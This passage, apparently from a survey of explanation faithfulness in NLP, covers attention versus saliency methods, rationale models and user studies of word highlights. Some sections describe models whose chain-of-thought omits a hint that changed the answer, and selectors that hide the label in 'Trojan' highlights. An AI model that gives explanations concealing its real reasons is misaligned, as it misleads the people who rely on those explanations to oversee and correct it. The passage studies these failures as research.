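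Serrano and Smith's erasure test suits the linearity assumption better than deleting words does, because the assumption is closer to true of the hidden states they ranked than of the words a reader sees in the heat map. In the film-review classifier, each hidden state contributes separately to the final sum, except that erasing one rescales the remaining weights, whereas each word can influence every state.

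Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform attention weights uses none of the three assumptions, because it concerns only the model's accuracy.

### Does every explanation have to be wrong somewhere?

Jacovi and Goldberg object to how researchers use these tests. A researcher typically finds a case where an explanation method violates one of the assumptions and concludes that the method is not faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this unproductive because they expect every method to fail eventually, and they call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information, and by the pigeonhole principle it must deviate from that reasoning on some inputs.

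Suppose a model's input records only whether each of 20 words is present. There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, about a million, but an explanation that names one top word has only 20 possible values. Because there are more inputs than explanations, some inputs must share an explanation, which is an example of the pigeonhole principle. On average, more than 50,000 inputs share each one. Unless the model processes all of those inputs in the same way, the explanation leaves out some differences in its reasoning.

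Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves a related result about explanations that are functions, such as decision trees. If such an explanation is simpler than the model, it must give a different output from the model for at least one input. Rao measures the complexity K of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it. If an explanation g agreed with the model f on every input, the two would be the same function, so K(g) would equal K(f) and g would not be simpler.

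This theorem concerns only outputs, and an explanation could match them all while describing the wrong reasoning. It also measures the complexity of the function, not the network that computes it. A network with millions of parameters may have learned only to look for "awful", in which case a one-line explanation could match it on every input. A heat map for one review makes no prediction about other reviews, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Rao also shows that explanations of a limited region can be much simpler than explanations of the whole model and still be accurate within that region.

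The pigeonhole argument also has a gap. It proves that a short explanation must leave something out, which Jacovi and Goldberg treat as a deviation from the model's reasoning. But if "awful" was the most important word in two reviews and the model also used different minor words in each, highlighting only "awful" is incomplete but not false. Bastings and Filippova's definition requires an accurate summary, which would be impossible if every omission were an error.

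Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make this distinction for the reasoning that language models write before they answer. In a common test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the hint changes the model's answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, they label the reasoning unfaithful. In Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments with three small models, at least 80 per cent of such cases received that label. They argue that the test confuses unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning.

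When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the supposedly unfaithful reasoning with three dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60 per cent of cases for one model and type of hint. The written reasoning had therefore affected those answers. They also had the models answer repeatedly. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it was close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma but below 0.5 for two versions of Meta's Llama. When the hint was in the question's formatting or metadata, more attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

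They show that leaving out a hint doesn't prove the rest of an explanation false. The omission can still mislead, because a user normally reads one explanation, not 16. If an explanation is meant only to name certain facts that played a part, leaving out the hint makes it incomplete. If it is meant to give the reasons for the answer, and the answer would have been different without the hint, the omission makes it wrong. For the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, an explanation that correctly cites earlier convictions but leaves out a decisive postcode is no better than one that invents a reason.

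### Degrees of faithfulness

Even if omissions are not always errors, a yes-or-no verdict based on one counterexample is little help to someone deciding whether to trust a particular heat map. Jacovi and Goldberg ask for measures that let researchers say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice. They suggest measuring degrees of faithfulness across models, tasks and regions of the input space, down to single inputs. They leave the exact definitions to others.

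Wiegreffe and Pinter's results show that adversaries differ in how much performance they lose, which a verdict of "an adversary exists" leaves out. For film-review sentences, an adversary with attention weights at a distance of 0.653 from the original's, close to the maximum, had an F1 score of 0.811, compared with 0.831 for the original. For diabetes records, an adversary at a similar distance, 0.646, scored 0.690, compared with 0.775. This drop in F1 was about four times as large, so even someone who accepts the model assumption should rate attention higher on the diabetes records than on the film reviews.

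Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate differences between tasks with an imagined method that is faithful for film-review sentiment but not for question answering. Several results suggest that attention is instead more faithful for question answering. Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Serrano and Smith's procedure of erasing hidden states in the order of their attention weights. An ordinary LSTM's decision changed quickly in question answering, but in other tasks they had to erase a large share of the states first. Wen and colleagues tried to train adversaries for question answering and for deciding whether one sentence implies another, but failed to obtain different attention weights. This failure is weaker evidence because a better training procedure might succeed. However, attention correlated less with gradients on questions about news articles than on film reviews, so the degree of faithfulness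 depends on the test as well as the task.

The faithfulness of a heat map also depends on the model. Mohankumar and colleagues trained LSTMs to keep their hidden states from becoming too alike. These models' decisions changed after far fewer erasures than the ordinary LSTM's, and shuffling their attention weights changed the output much more. A researcher who wants faithful heat maps may therefore do better to change the model than to look for another way of explaining it.

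Eshbaugh's second experiment shows how much faithfulness can vary between regions of the input. The network predicted Californian house prices after training on the middle 80 per cent of the income range. A linear copy reproduced about 65 per cent of the variation in the network's predictions, both in that range and for the tenth of areas with the highest incomes, but only 29 per cent for the tenth with the lowest. An average for the whole state would overstate how faithful the copy is in the poorest areas.

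### Consistency and sufficiency

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, turned the idea of degrees into two formal measures. Their example is a classifier that identifies the landscape in a photograph. It labels one picture "savannah", and the explanation is "contains a zebra". Consistency requires that other pictures with the same explanation also get the label "savannah". Sufficiency requires this of every picture that contains a zebra, even one whose explanation is "contains a baobab tree". For an input x with label f(x) and explanation e(x), the measures are

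consistency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x′) = e(x) )

sufficiency(x) = P( f(x′) = f(x), given that e(x) is true of x′ )

where x′ is a random input of the kind the model receives in use. Averaging over all inputs gives a score for the whole method. (Sufficiency also has another meaning in erasure tests, where it is the fall in a class's probability when only the highlighted words remain.)

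Suppose ten reviews contain "awful", and a classifier labels eight of them negative. A heat map highlights "awful" in six of those eight. For each of these six, consistency is 6/6 = 1 and sufficiency is 8/10 = 0.8. Both measures treat a highlight as a rule, roughly "reviews with this word get this label". A highlight of both "not" and "good" is treated as a rule about the two words together, so neither measure depends on the assumption that words contribute independently.

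Consistency alone is easy to achieve. A system could highlight "the" in every review the model classifies as negative and "a" in every review it classifies as positive. Its consistency would be 1 even though the words had no influence on the model. Its sufficiency would be lower, because many positive reviews also contain "the". Dasgupta and colleagues prove that SHAP, a popular method that gives each feature of an input a score inspired by Shapley values, also has perfect consistency. The scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two inputs with identical scores must have the same output.

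Four kinds of highlight were tested on short film reviews. The classifier was linear, with one fixed coefficient per word, so its score satisfied the linearity assumption exactly.

| Highlighted words | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 |
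| All words | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Anchors looks for a few words whose presence nearly always coincides with the predicted label. The top row is an arg-max explanation under ideal conditions, because the words contribute independently and the highlighted word has the largest coefficient. It scores best, but still well below 1, partly because the remaining words can together outweigh the top word, so even a correct arg-max explanation doesn't determine the label.

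Another reason is that the estimates can be lower than the true values. By definition, highlighting all the words has a consistency and sufficiency of 1, since only an identical review has the same explanation. But Dasgupta and colleagues estimate the measures by comparing reviews that share an explanation. They can't check an explanation this way if it occurs only once in the sample, so they give it no credit. In another experiment, they used a decision tree with 2,048 leaves as both the model and the explanation, so the true value was 1. They needed 4,300 examples before the estimate reached 0.9.

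These measures share fidelity's main limitation, which is that they measure only the degree to which explanations agree with predictions. Whether the explanations also match the model's reasoning has to be inferred. Dasgupta and colleagues show that consistency equals the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and guesses each label as often as it occurs with that explanation. In the dataset where every negative review contains both "awful" and "1/10", highlighting "1/10" would score perfectly on both measures, even though the classifier looks for "awful".

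They do make precise how faithfulness varies with the inputs. Dasgupta and colleagues divided census records into two populations and used the same classifier on both. About 90 per cent of people in the first population earned no more than $50,000, while the second had roughly equal numbers above and below that income. Of four explanation methods, Anchors was the most consistent in the first population, at 0.934, and SHAP in the second, at 0.885. Dasgupta and colleagues advise checking a method's faithfulness on the people or texts it will be applied to before using it, and they expect the check to need repeating as those people or texts change.

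## June 2020: what readers take highlighted words to claim

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) called the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, two months after they published their criteria for it. They had found a family of models whose highlights were faithful by design but could still be useless to a reader.

These models have two parts. A selector processes the whole text and marks some of the words. A predictor receives only the marked words and outputs the label. If x is the text and h is a list with a 1 for each marked word and a 0 for every other word, then

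h = selector(x)

label = predictor(h ⊙ x)

where ⊙ blanks out the words with a 0. The design comes from Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, who trained such a model without showing it any words that people had marked. Unmarked words can't reach the predictor, so researchers accepted the highlight, or rationale, as faithful. An attention heat map has no such guarantee, because the hidden state at "good" may already contain information from "not".

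### A label hidden in the choice of words

The guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector sees the whole text and may work out the label before it marks anything. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple case. An ordinary classifier first labels the full review. The selector then marks the first word if the label is positive and the first two words if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count words. For "not a good film" it receives "not a" and outputs "negative".

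This system can be as accurate as the classifier hidden inside it, and the predictor uses only the highlighted words. But the highlight doesn't show why the review is negative. In a version that is harder to spot, the selector marks the three most negative words whenever the hidden classifier outputs "negative". A reader would find these highlights reasonable, but they show just as little about how the classifier reached its label.

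A single marked feature can be enough for such a code. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues proved this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) for tasks where the input fully determines the label and has at least as many features as there are labels. The selector can assign one position to each label and mark only that position. Training that penalises every extra mark favours this solution. In one experiment, a predictor recognised handwritten digits with 96 per cent accuracy from one selected pixel per image.

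Jethani and colleagues also proved that these models can leave out a feature whose only role is to determine which other features matter. Their example is troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If a patient's troponin is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether the patient will die, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. The selector can mark the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever marking the troponin value that determines which to use.

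Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether trained models contain such codes by trying to predict a model's decisions from the positions of the marked words alone. With the 2016 design, their predictions were correct for 69.1 per cent of IMDB film reviews, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and for 41.4 per cent of AG News articles, where it would give 25 per cent. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove that the predictor used the positions. A selector might mark more words in negative reviews because those reviews contain more criticism. But nothing in the design prevents a code. They call a highlight that conveys information in a way its readers wouldn't expect a "Trojan explanation".

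The problem still occurs in models newer than those of 2020. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) shows a positive beer review in which the selector marked only a full stop, though the example was chosen for effect. Liu and colleagues also trained a predictor on a random tenth of each review, and it reached about 95 per cent accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so the fragments contained little real evidence. Liu and colleagues conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. It may partly have memorised the training reviews, since its accuracy didn't carry over well to new ones.

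A highlight can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose that "Iran" often occurs in negative training reviews, and that the selector has learned to imitate human highlights, in which people avoid citing a country as a reason. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but highlights "disappointed", and the predictor then outputs "negative". Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive. A reader would take the error for an innocent misunderstanding of "disappointed" and miss the prejudice about a country.

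### Causal and social attribution

Jacovi and Goldberg explain these failures with a distinction from social science. Causal attribution describes the chain of events that produced a decision. Here, the selector marked some words and the predictor then computed a label from them. Social attribution concerns the intentions people perceive. In his survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller describes it as how people explain others' behaviour, not what really causes it. People readily attribute intentions, and in a 1944 experiment they did so even to moving geometric shapes. Someone who sees highlighted words likewise assumes the marks have a purpose, such as picking out the important parts before making a decision.

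In this scheme, an explanation is faithful if its causal attribution is accurate. Aligned faithfulness also requires the model to behave according to the intention that readers attribute to it. The system that marks one word or two is faithful in the first sense, because its predictor received only "not a". It isn't aligned, because readers assume the meaning of the highlighted words mattered, when only their number did.

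Designers control the causal chain but not how readers interpret it. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want designers to start with the behaviour readers expect and then build a model that has to behave that way. The expected behaviour may differ between tasks and uses.

### Summary or evidence

Readers can reasonably take highlighted words as a summary, like the passages a student underlines before knowing the exam questions, or as evidence, like the passages a lawyer marks to support a case. Jacovi and Goldberg list the claims that each reading involves.

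| Claim about the highlighted words | Summary | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They support the decision. | not claimed | yes |
| They are enough for making the decision. | yes | yes |
| Their selection came before the decision and didn't depend on it. | yes | no |
| They include all the information behind the decision. | yes | no |

In a model that selects and then predicts, a selector exposed to the labels in training can reach a decision before it selects, so none of these claims is certain. The highlight appears to be a summary, but Jacovi and Goldberg think it could be a true one only if the selector had no access to the task, and they knew of no such model. They also point out that selecting first reduces accuracy. On nine datasets, the 2016 design made between 7 and 160 per cent more errors than a comparable classifier that used the full text, whereas people can highlight their reasons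 without making worse decisions.

The arg-max definition works only if readers take the highlighted words as evidence. Importance scores explain a prediction the model has already made from the whole text, so the top words don't summarise the text, although the definition requires them to summarise the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg compare a heat map reduced to its top words with evidence that need not be sufficient. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", for example, "slow" had the highest leave-one-out score but would have produced a score of only 0.05 alone.

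However, an arg-max explanation also implies that no other word mattered more, whereas a lawyer can cite a relevant passage as evidence without implying that it is the strongest one. Evidence must also support the decision, but an unsigned gradient score may give the highest rank to a word that counts against it.

### Predicting first

Jacovi and Goldberg propose a different order, which they call predict-select-verify. The predictor first labels the full text. The selector then marks some words, and a final check confirms that the predictor outputs the same label for those words alone. The selector can no longer influence the decision, and the accuracy is the same as the ordinary classifier's.

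According to Jacovi and Goldberg, this scheme rules out Trojan explanations and selectors that dictate the decision. It prevents the selector from causing the decision, but a highlight can still leave out the decisive word. If the predictor also outputs "negative" for "disappointed" alone, that highlight passes the check even though "Iran" was the deciding word in the full review. Jacovi and Goldberg claim only that the highlight supports the decision, not that it contains all the evidence, which a reader looking for prejudice would need.

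Zheng and colleagues prefer the original order, with an understandable selector that gathers evidence impartially. They also object that a predictor may respond arbitrarily to a text with most of its words blanked out. Jacovi and Goldberg had tried to reduce this risk by including randomly highlighted texts in the predictor's training.

Many highlights can pass the check, and some are trivial, such as "nice" in a long, mixed review of a book holder. To choose among them, Jacovi and Goldberg rely on the finding that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" explains why he drank water rather than nothing, but not why he chose water over tea.

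A contrastive highlight answers this kind of question about a label. Suppose the model gives a text the label c and the reader expected ĉ. The reader marks the words h that seem to support ĉ. If the predictor doesn't output ĉ for those words alone, the reader learns that the model doesn't treat them as sufficient evidence for ĉ. If it does, a search finds the smallest extension of h that restores the original label:

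h_c = the smallest highlight that contains h and at least one more word, with predictor(h_c ⊙ x) = c

The added words explain why the label is c rather than ĉ.

This procedure distinguishes the two models of "not good", whose Shapley heat maps were identical. Both give the phrase a score of −1. A reader who expected a positive score marks "good". The model that reverses signs gives "good" alone a score of +1, and adding "not" brings the score back to −1, so "not" is the contrastive highlight. The model that adds fixed word scores gives "good" a score of 0, which shows the reader that it doesn't treat "good" as positive.

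Jacovi and Goldberg's examples come from a BERT classifier of news articles, which filed a business story about a flaw in Siemens phones under science and technology. An automatic version of the procedure found that the classifier would have chosen "business" without the headline, and that adding back just "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" was enough to change the label. A developer learns from this where the error came from, although three answers again tie for shortest. The search is also by brute force, so long texts are as much of a problem as for exact Shapley values. The paper illustrates the method but doesn't test whether it helps readers.

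### How people read word highlights

Aligned faithfulness depends on what readers infer from a highlight, which experiments can test. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 150 short review sentences to each of 50 people. The words had red backgrounds of varying strength, supposedly showing their importance to a sentiment classifier. For each sentence, participants rated one word's importance to the model from 1 to 7. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so they could separate the effect of colour from that of the words themselves.

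Colour had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, so people broadly understood the display. But longer words also received higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters, perhaps because their coloured area was larger, and words in longer sentences received lower ones. Strongly positive or negative words received higher ratings than their colour warranted, which suggests that participants mixed in their own view of what mattered. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because they doubted its importance, "even though the AI coded it as red color".

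Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a supposed fact-checking model, and then in English with 60 people and real Integrated Gradients scores. Word length affected the ratings in all three experiments, and sentence length affected them in the first two. The effect of positive and negative words did not reappear with the real scores, so the evidence for it is weaker. Showing importance with bars beside the text instead of colours removed the effect of word length. Adjusting the colours to cancel the expected errors removed a gradual change in ratings over the session, but caused word length to distort the ratings in a different way.

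A word's neighbours also affect how important readers think it is. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), 100 people rated the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" could raise the perceived importance of "York", while a strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase could lower it. These effects changed direction when the researchers used real scores. They describe the study as proof only that such effects exist, but that is enough to question the assumption that readers take in each word's score separately.

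Readers also draw conclusions from missing colour. In Schuff and colleagues' first experiment, one participant wrote of a pale word that the model "probably didn't even notice the last name". *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating which parts of a language model's answer are uncertain, similarly warns that users may assume someone has checked the text its highlights leave unmarked.

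These rating experiments don't show whether misreadings lead to worse decisions. *HoT* (2025) comes closer to testing this. Its method has language models mark the facts they use in a question and its answer. In its experiment, 63 students judged whether answers were correct, each seeing them either with or without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
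| Correct judgements when the answer was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Correct judgements when the answer was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

The highlights made students faster and more inclined to accept an answer. On these figures, highlights improve judgements overall only if the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. The highlights showed facts the model had tagged rather than importance scores, but they had the persuasive effect that Jacovi and Goldberg feared in the judge's case.

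Even readers with technical training may not grasp how a selector works. Zheng and colleagues showed ten of a model's highlights to graduate students who knew machine learning, then asked them to match highlights to slightly reworded versions of a sentence. The students got 45 of 80 pairs right, when guessing would have given about 40. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for fake-review detection, participants suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why those words mattered, which readers otherwise have to infer for themselves.

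### Does plausibility come back in?

Although aligned faithfulness depends on readers' expectations, Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as a standard. They would not require highlights to be convincing, even though this might exclude Trojan explanations, which usually look odd. In their view, an explainer may want to persuade, but the reader wants to understand the decision, whether or not it is correct. When a model is wrong, they compare the difference between an honest explanation and a persuasive one to that between an innocent mistake and a lie.

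For Jacovi and Goldberg, alignment concerns how a highlight conveys information, and readers judge whether the reasons are good. So a highlight that correctly presents "the" as evidence is aligned, no matter how implausible it looks.

Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of a Trojan explanation blurs this distinction because it refers to what users find unintuitive. One example is a highlight that marks commas for one label and full stops for another. But if a classifier relies on commas, the user needs to see them highlighted. The two cases differ in whether the commas influenced the decision or the selector marked them to signal a decision it had already made. Removing the commas from the full text and running the model again would help tell the cases apart, and that test doesn't depend on anyone's intuition.

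In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) separate the evidence taken from a model, such as its attention weights, from the meaning people give it. They warn that social attribution can produce a plausible but unfaithful meaning. Aligned faithfulness guards against this only if researchers establish the causal chain independently of what readers believe.

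Jacovi and Goldberg later worked with Bastings and Filippova to relax the requirement of faithfulness in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022). Under the paper's standard, an explanation succeeds if the reader's understanding of the model stays free of contradictions as the reader observes more of its behaviour. Faithfulness is then "useful but not necessary". This standard is stricter than plausibility, because new observations can refute a convincing explanation. But some false beliefs can still pass, such as the belief that a classifier relies on "awful" when it relies on a "1/10" that always appears with it.

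## October 2020: the argument for saliency methods over attention

The participants in these experiments stood in for ordinary users of a model. In October 2020, Bastings and Filippova argued that the debate about attention had mostly concerned someone else, the developer who builds and corrects the model, although the papers often left this unsaid. They asked why a developer would look for the important words in attention weights when researchers had designed saliency methods for exactly that purpose. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

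1. The goal of the explanation is to find the input tokens that are most relevant to a prediction.
2. The user is a model developer, who needs faithfulness more than plausibility.
3. Saliency methods typically take in the whole computation from the word embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one point in it, where the hidden states may already contain information from other words.
4. Saliency methods therefore suit this goal and this user better.

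Plausibility matters less to developers because they want to understand and perhaps improve a model that need not share human intuitions. Once the goal and the user are stated, Bastings and Filippova consider it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention". They reject convenience as a defence, since a developer can compute gradients with one line of code, and the extra backward pass through the network takes little computation. They also find it ironic that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients, because anyone who trusts gradients that much could use them as the explanation. They cite a 2019 study in which saliency methods matched words to their translations better than attention did, even though attention heat maps began in translation.

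### Four ways to score a word

Bastings and Filippova describe several saliency methods without endorsing any of them. In the formulas below, f(x) is the model's output for the predicted class, xₜ is the embedding of token t, and ∇ₜf(x) is the vector of slopes of the output with respect to that embedding. The length of this vector is the gradient score used in the 2019 experiments.

Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products:

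sₜ = ∇ₜf(x) · xₜ

If the slopes are 0.3 and −0.4 and the embedding is 2 and 1, the score is (0.3 × 2) + (−0.4 × 1) = 0.2, and the length of the gradient is 0.5. Unlike the length, the score can be negative, so it can mark a word that counts against the prediction.

Bastings and Filippova say that the two scores measure different things, which they call sensitivity and saliency. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the input changed, and saliency is how much the actual input contributed to the output. The function

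f(a, b) = 10a + b

shows the difference. At a = 0.1 and b = 5, the output is 6. The slopes are 10 and 1, so the function is far more sensitive to a. But the slopes times the inputs are 1 and 5, so b supplies most of the output. An arg-max explanation would name a under one measure and b under the other. By this distinction, the length of the gradient doesn't measure saliency at all.

Saying that b supplies 5 of the 6 assumes a comparison with zero. If b is nearly always 5 and a is usually 0, a is why this output is higher than usual. The comparison with zero is harder to justify for words, because an embedding of zeros doesn't mean the word is absent.

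Integrated gradients makes the comparison explicit. The user chooses a baseline text b, such as all zeros or a row of the symbols that stand for a hidden word. The method then moves from the baseline to the real text in m equal steps and averages the gradients on the way:

sₜ = (xₜ − bₜ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ₜf(b + (k/m)(x − b)), with k running from 1 to m

Averaging deals with saturation, in which the output has stopped responding to an input that raised it earlier. This happens in the model with "awful" and "terrible". Without "slow", the model is f(a, t) = 0.9 × min(a + t, 1), where a and t are 1 if the words are present and 0 if they aren't. When both are present, a + t is 2 and a small change in either doesn't affect the output, so both gradients are 0, and so is gradient times input. But on the path from a baseline with neither word, each gradient is 0.9 for the first half and 0 for the second.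 The average is 0.45, so each word gets 0.45, the same as its Shapley value. If the baseline already contains "terrible", both words get 0, because adding "awful" changes nothing. Averaging also takes more computation, because it needs m gradients for each text instead of one.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and hands it back through the network, one layer at a time. In its basic form, each unit divides its relevance R among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

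Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to unit j. In the film review "not a good film", the hidden state at "good" contributed −1.2 to the total of −1.9. If the attention weights are treated as fixed numbers, that state receives a relevance of −1.2, which is then divided among its inputs. Suppose three quarters of the state's content came from "not". Then "not" receives −0.9 and "good" keeps −0.3. "Not" also gets −0.4 from its own hidden state, which brings it to −1.3. The total is still −1.9, but "not" now ranks first, whereas the attention heat map put "good" first.

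The developer has to choose a division rule for each kind of layer and program a special backward pass. Sarpong and Commey count the choice of rule among the hidden choices that determine what an attribution score means. Bastings and Filippova cite a comparison in which the method worked better than gradients on text classification.

Occlusion is the leave-one-out score in the version that sets the token's embedding to zeros:

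sₜ = f(x) − f(x with xₜ = 0)

In 2016, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky measured how much a word matters to a model in general by averaging the effect of erasing it over a whole dataset. Bastings and Filippova instead apply erasure to a single text.

### Suited to the goal, but accurate?

The premise about the whole computation is a good reason to distrust attention weights, but it doesn't show that saliency scores are right. In the review with "awful" and "terrible", the gradient accounts for every step from the words to the output but is still 0 for the only two words that matter. A method designed to find the important words can also fail to find them. Whether saliency methods succeed has to be tested in experiments, which have given mixed results.

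The argument also compares two families of methods, but a developer has to pick one method. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion can each rank a different word first, so the advice to use saliency doesn't determine which word to highlight.

Bastings and Filippova acknowledge several problems with saliency methods. They cite Kindermans and colleagues, who found that some of these methods gave different heat maps for networks that computed the same output. They also note that erasing a word can produce a text unlike anything in the training data. Deleting "good" from the example review left "not a film" and lowered the probability of "negative" from 0.87 to 0.70. Some of that fall may come from the odd wording rather than the loss of "good", and the score doesn't show how much.

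They consider the limits of the format a more fundamental problem. A set of separate word scores can't express that "not" reverses "good". An extension of integrated gradients scores pairs of words, which helps with "not good", but an average film review has nearly 16,000 pairs. Even with scores for pairs, they doubt that anyone can fully understand a deep model's prediction from the input tokens alone. These limits weaken the claim that saliency scores summarise the model's reasoning, but they aren't a reason to prefer attention, which also gives one number per token.

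The premise that the user is a developer is narrower than it needs to be. The judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example needs an accurate explanation at least as much as a developer does. If the argument works for developers, it works for anyone who will act on the apparent reasons for a model's output.

*Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), gives two reasons to keep using attention for explanation. First, models learn attention weights anyway to improve their performance, so it would be useful if the same weights could explain predictions without additional tools. Second, the debate has led researchers to develop models with more faithful attention. The first benefit depends on attention being faithful, which is the point in dispute. The second reason supports research more than it supports using the attention heat maps of existing models.

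Later work offers a stronger reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' method combines attention heads to predict the effect of removing text. This serves the goal that Bastings and Filippova set, so one can argue for using attention this way. But the method uses attention weights as inputs to a saliency score, and the effects of removal determine how much each head counts.

### Scores that add up

Integrated gradients produces scores that add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that methods with this property and a second one can still be useless for some common purposes.

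- A method is complete if the scores sum to f(x) − E f(X), where E f(X) is the model's average output over the baseline inputs.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the score of a feature depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both. The gradient, gradient times input and occlusion aren't complete, as their scores of 0 for "awful" and "terrible" show.

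Suppose a user wants to know whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and has only the scores to go by. Specificity is the user's worst chance of being right among models where the output rises, and sensitivity is the worst chance among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with a 0.5 chance of being right in each case. The result holds for any two patterns of behaviour near the input, as long as the baseline includes values farther away and the models can combine straight-line pieces, as ordinary neural networks can.

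The proof constructs models with the same score and different behaviour. For one feature with value 1 and baseline 0, the score is f(1) − f(0). The model f(z) = z has a score of 1, and its output is rising at z = 1. Another model's output rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1.5 at z = 0.5, then falls to 1 at z = 1. Its score is also 1, but its output is falling at z = 1. The scores can't distinguish these models, but the gradients at z = 1, which are 1 and −1, can.

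To test whether the problem is limited to contrived models, Bilodeau and colleagues also calculated how often the sign is wrong in a very simple family, f(z) = az² − z and its higher powers. If the baseline values average 0 and their squares average ½, then at z = 1 the slope is 2a − 1 and the score is a/2 − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2, which happens 29 per cent of the time if a comes from a standard normal distribution.

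Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They tested whether a feature's score could be used to tell if the model responded to that feature at all, and to tell the direction of the feature's effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

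### What the theorems imply about the top token

Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy completeness and linearity, and the problem follows from satisfying them. Sarpong and Commey's summary of the theorem, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, is therefore not quite accurate.

A more general version of the theorem covers the scores of several features, and therefore their ranking. For example, suppose a model adds two functions of one feature each, and both features are 1 with baselines of 0. The first function rises from 0 to 5 as its feature goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. The second equals its feature. The scores are 5 and 1, so the first feature ranks highest, although a small change to it doesn't change the output. The ranking is therefore wrong for a user who wants to know which small change would affect the output.

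It is right, however, if the user wants to know which feature makes the largest difference when replaced by its baseline, because setting the first feature to 0 lowers the output by 5. In every model that Bilodeau and colleagues construct for the proof, the score equals the average effect of replacing the feature with its baseline value. So the theorem doesn't refute an arg-max explanation if it is read as a claim about replacing words with the baseline. But even that claim can be false when words interact. In the model that reverses signs, "good" has a Shapley value of 0 in "not good", but deleting it changes the output from −1 to 0. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that made this kind of mistake by treating Shapley values close to zero as proof that an eligibility rule had no effect.

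The theorem assumes inputs that can change by tiny amounts, so applying it to text needs some care. Embeddings can change this way, but a slightly altered embedding usually corresponds to no word, and few readers of a heat map want to know about such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues say that similar results hold for inputs with more than a few discrete values. A position in a text can hold any of thousands of words, so the score of "good" against a blank baseline doesn't necessarily show what would happen if the reviewer had written "decent".

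The theorem is also about what a user can conclude without further knowledge of the model. It doesn't imply that every score is wrong, and it doesn't apply to linear models. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to find out, with over 90 per cent sensitivity, whether a model responds to small changes in ten pixels. Questions about text sometimes take far fewer runs. Finding out whether deleting a particular word changes the output takes one extra run, and the change in output is the word's leave-one-out score.

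### Can anyone intervene on attention alone?

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020) drew a more radical objection to attention from philosophy of science. Their paper, *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, started from James Woodward's account of causal explanation, in which you show that A causes C by changing A and observing a change in C, while holding fixed anything else that could affect C. Woodward calls such a change to A a surgical intervention.

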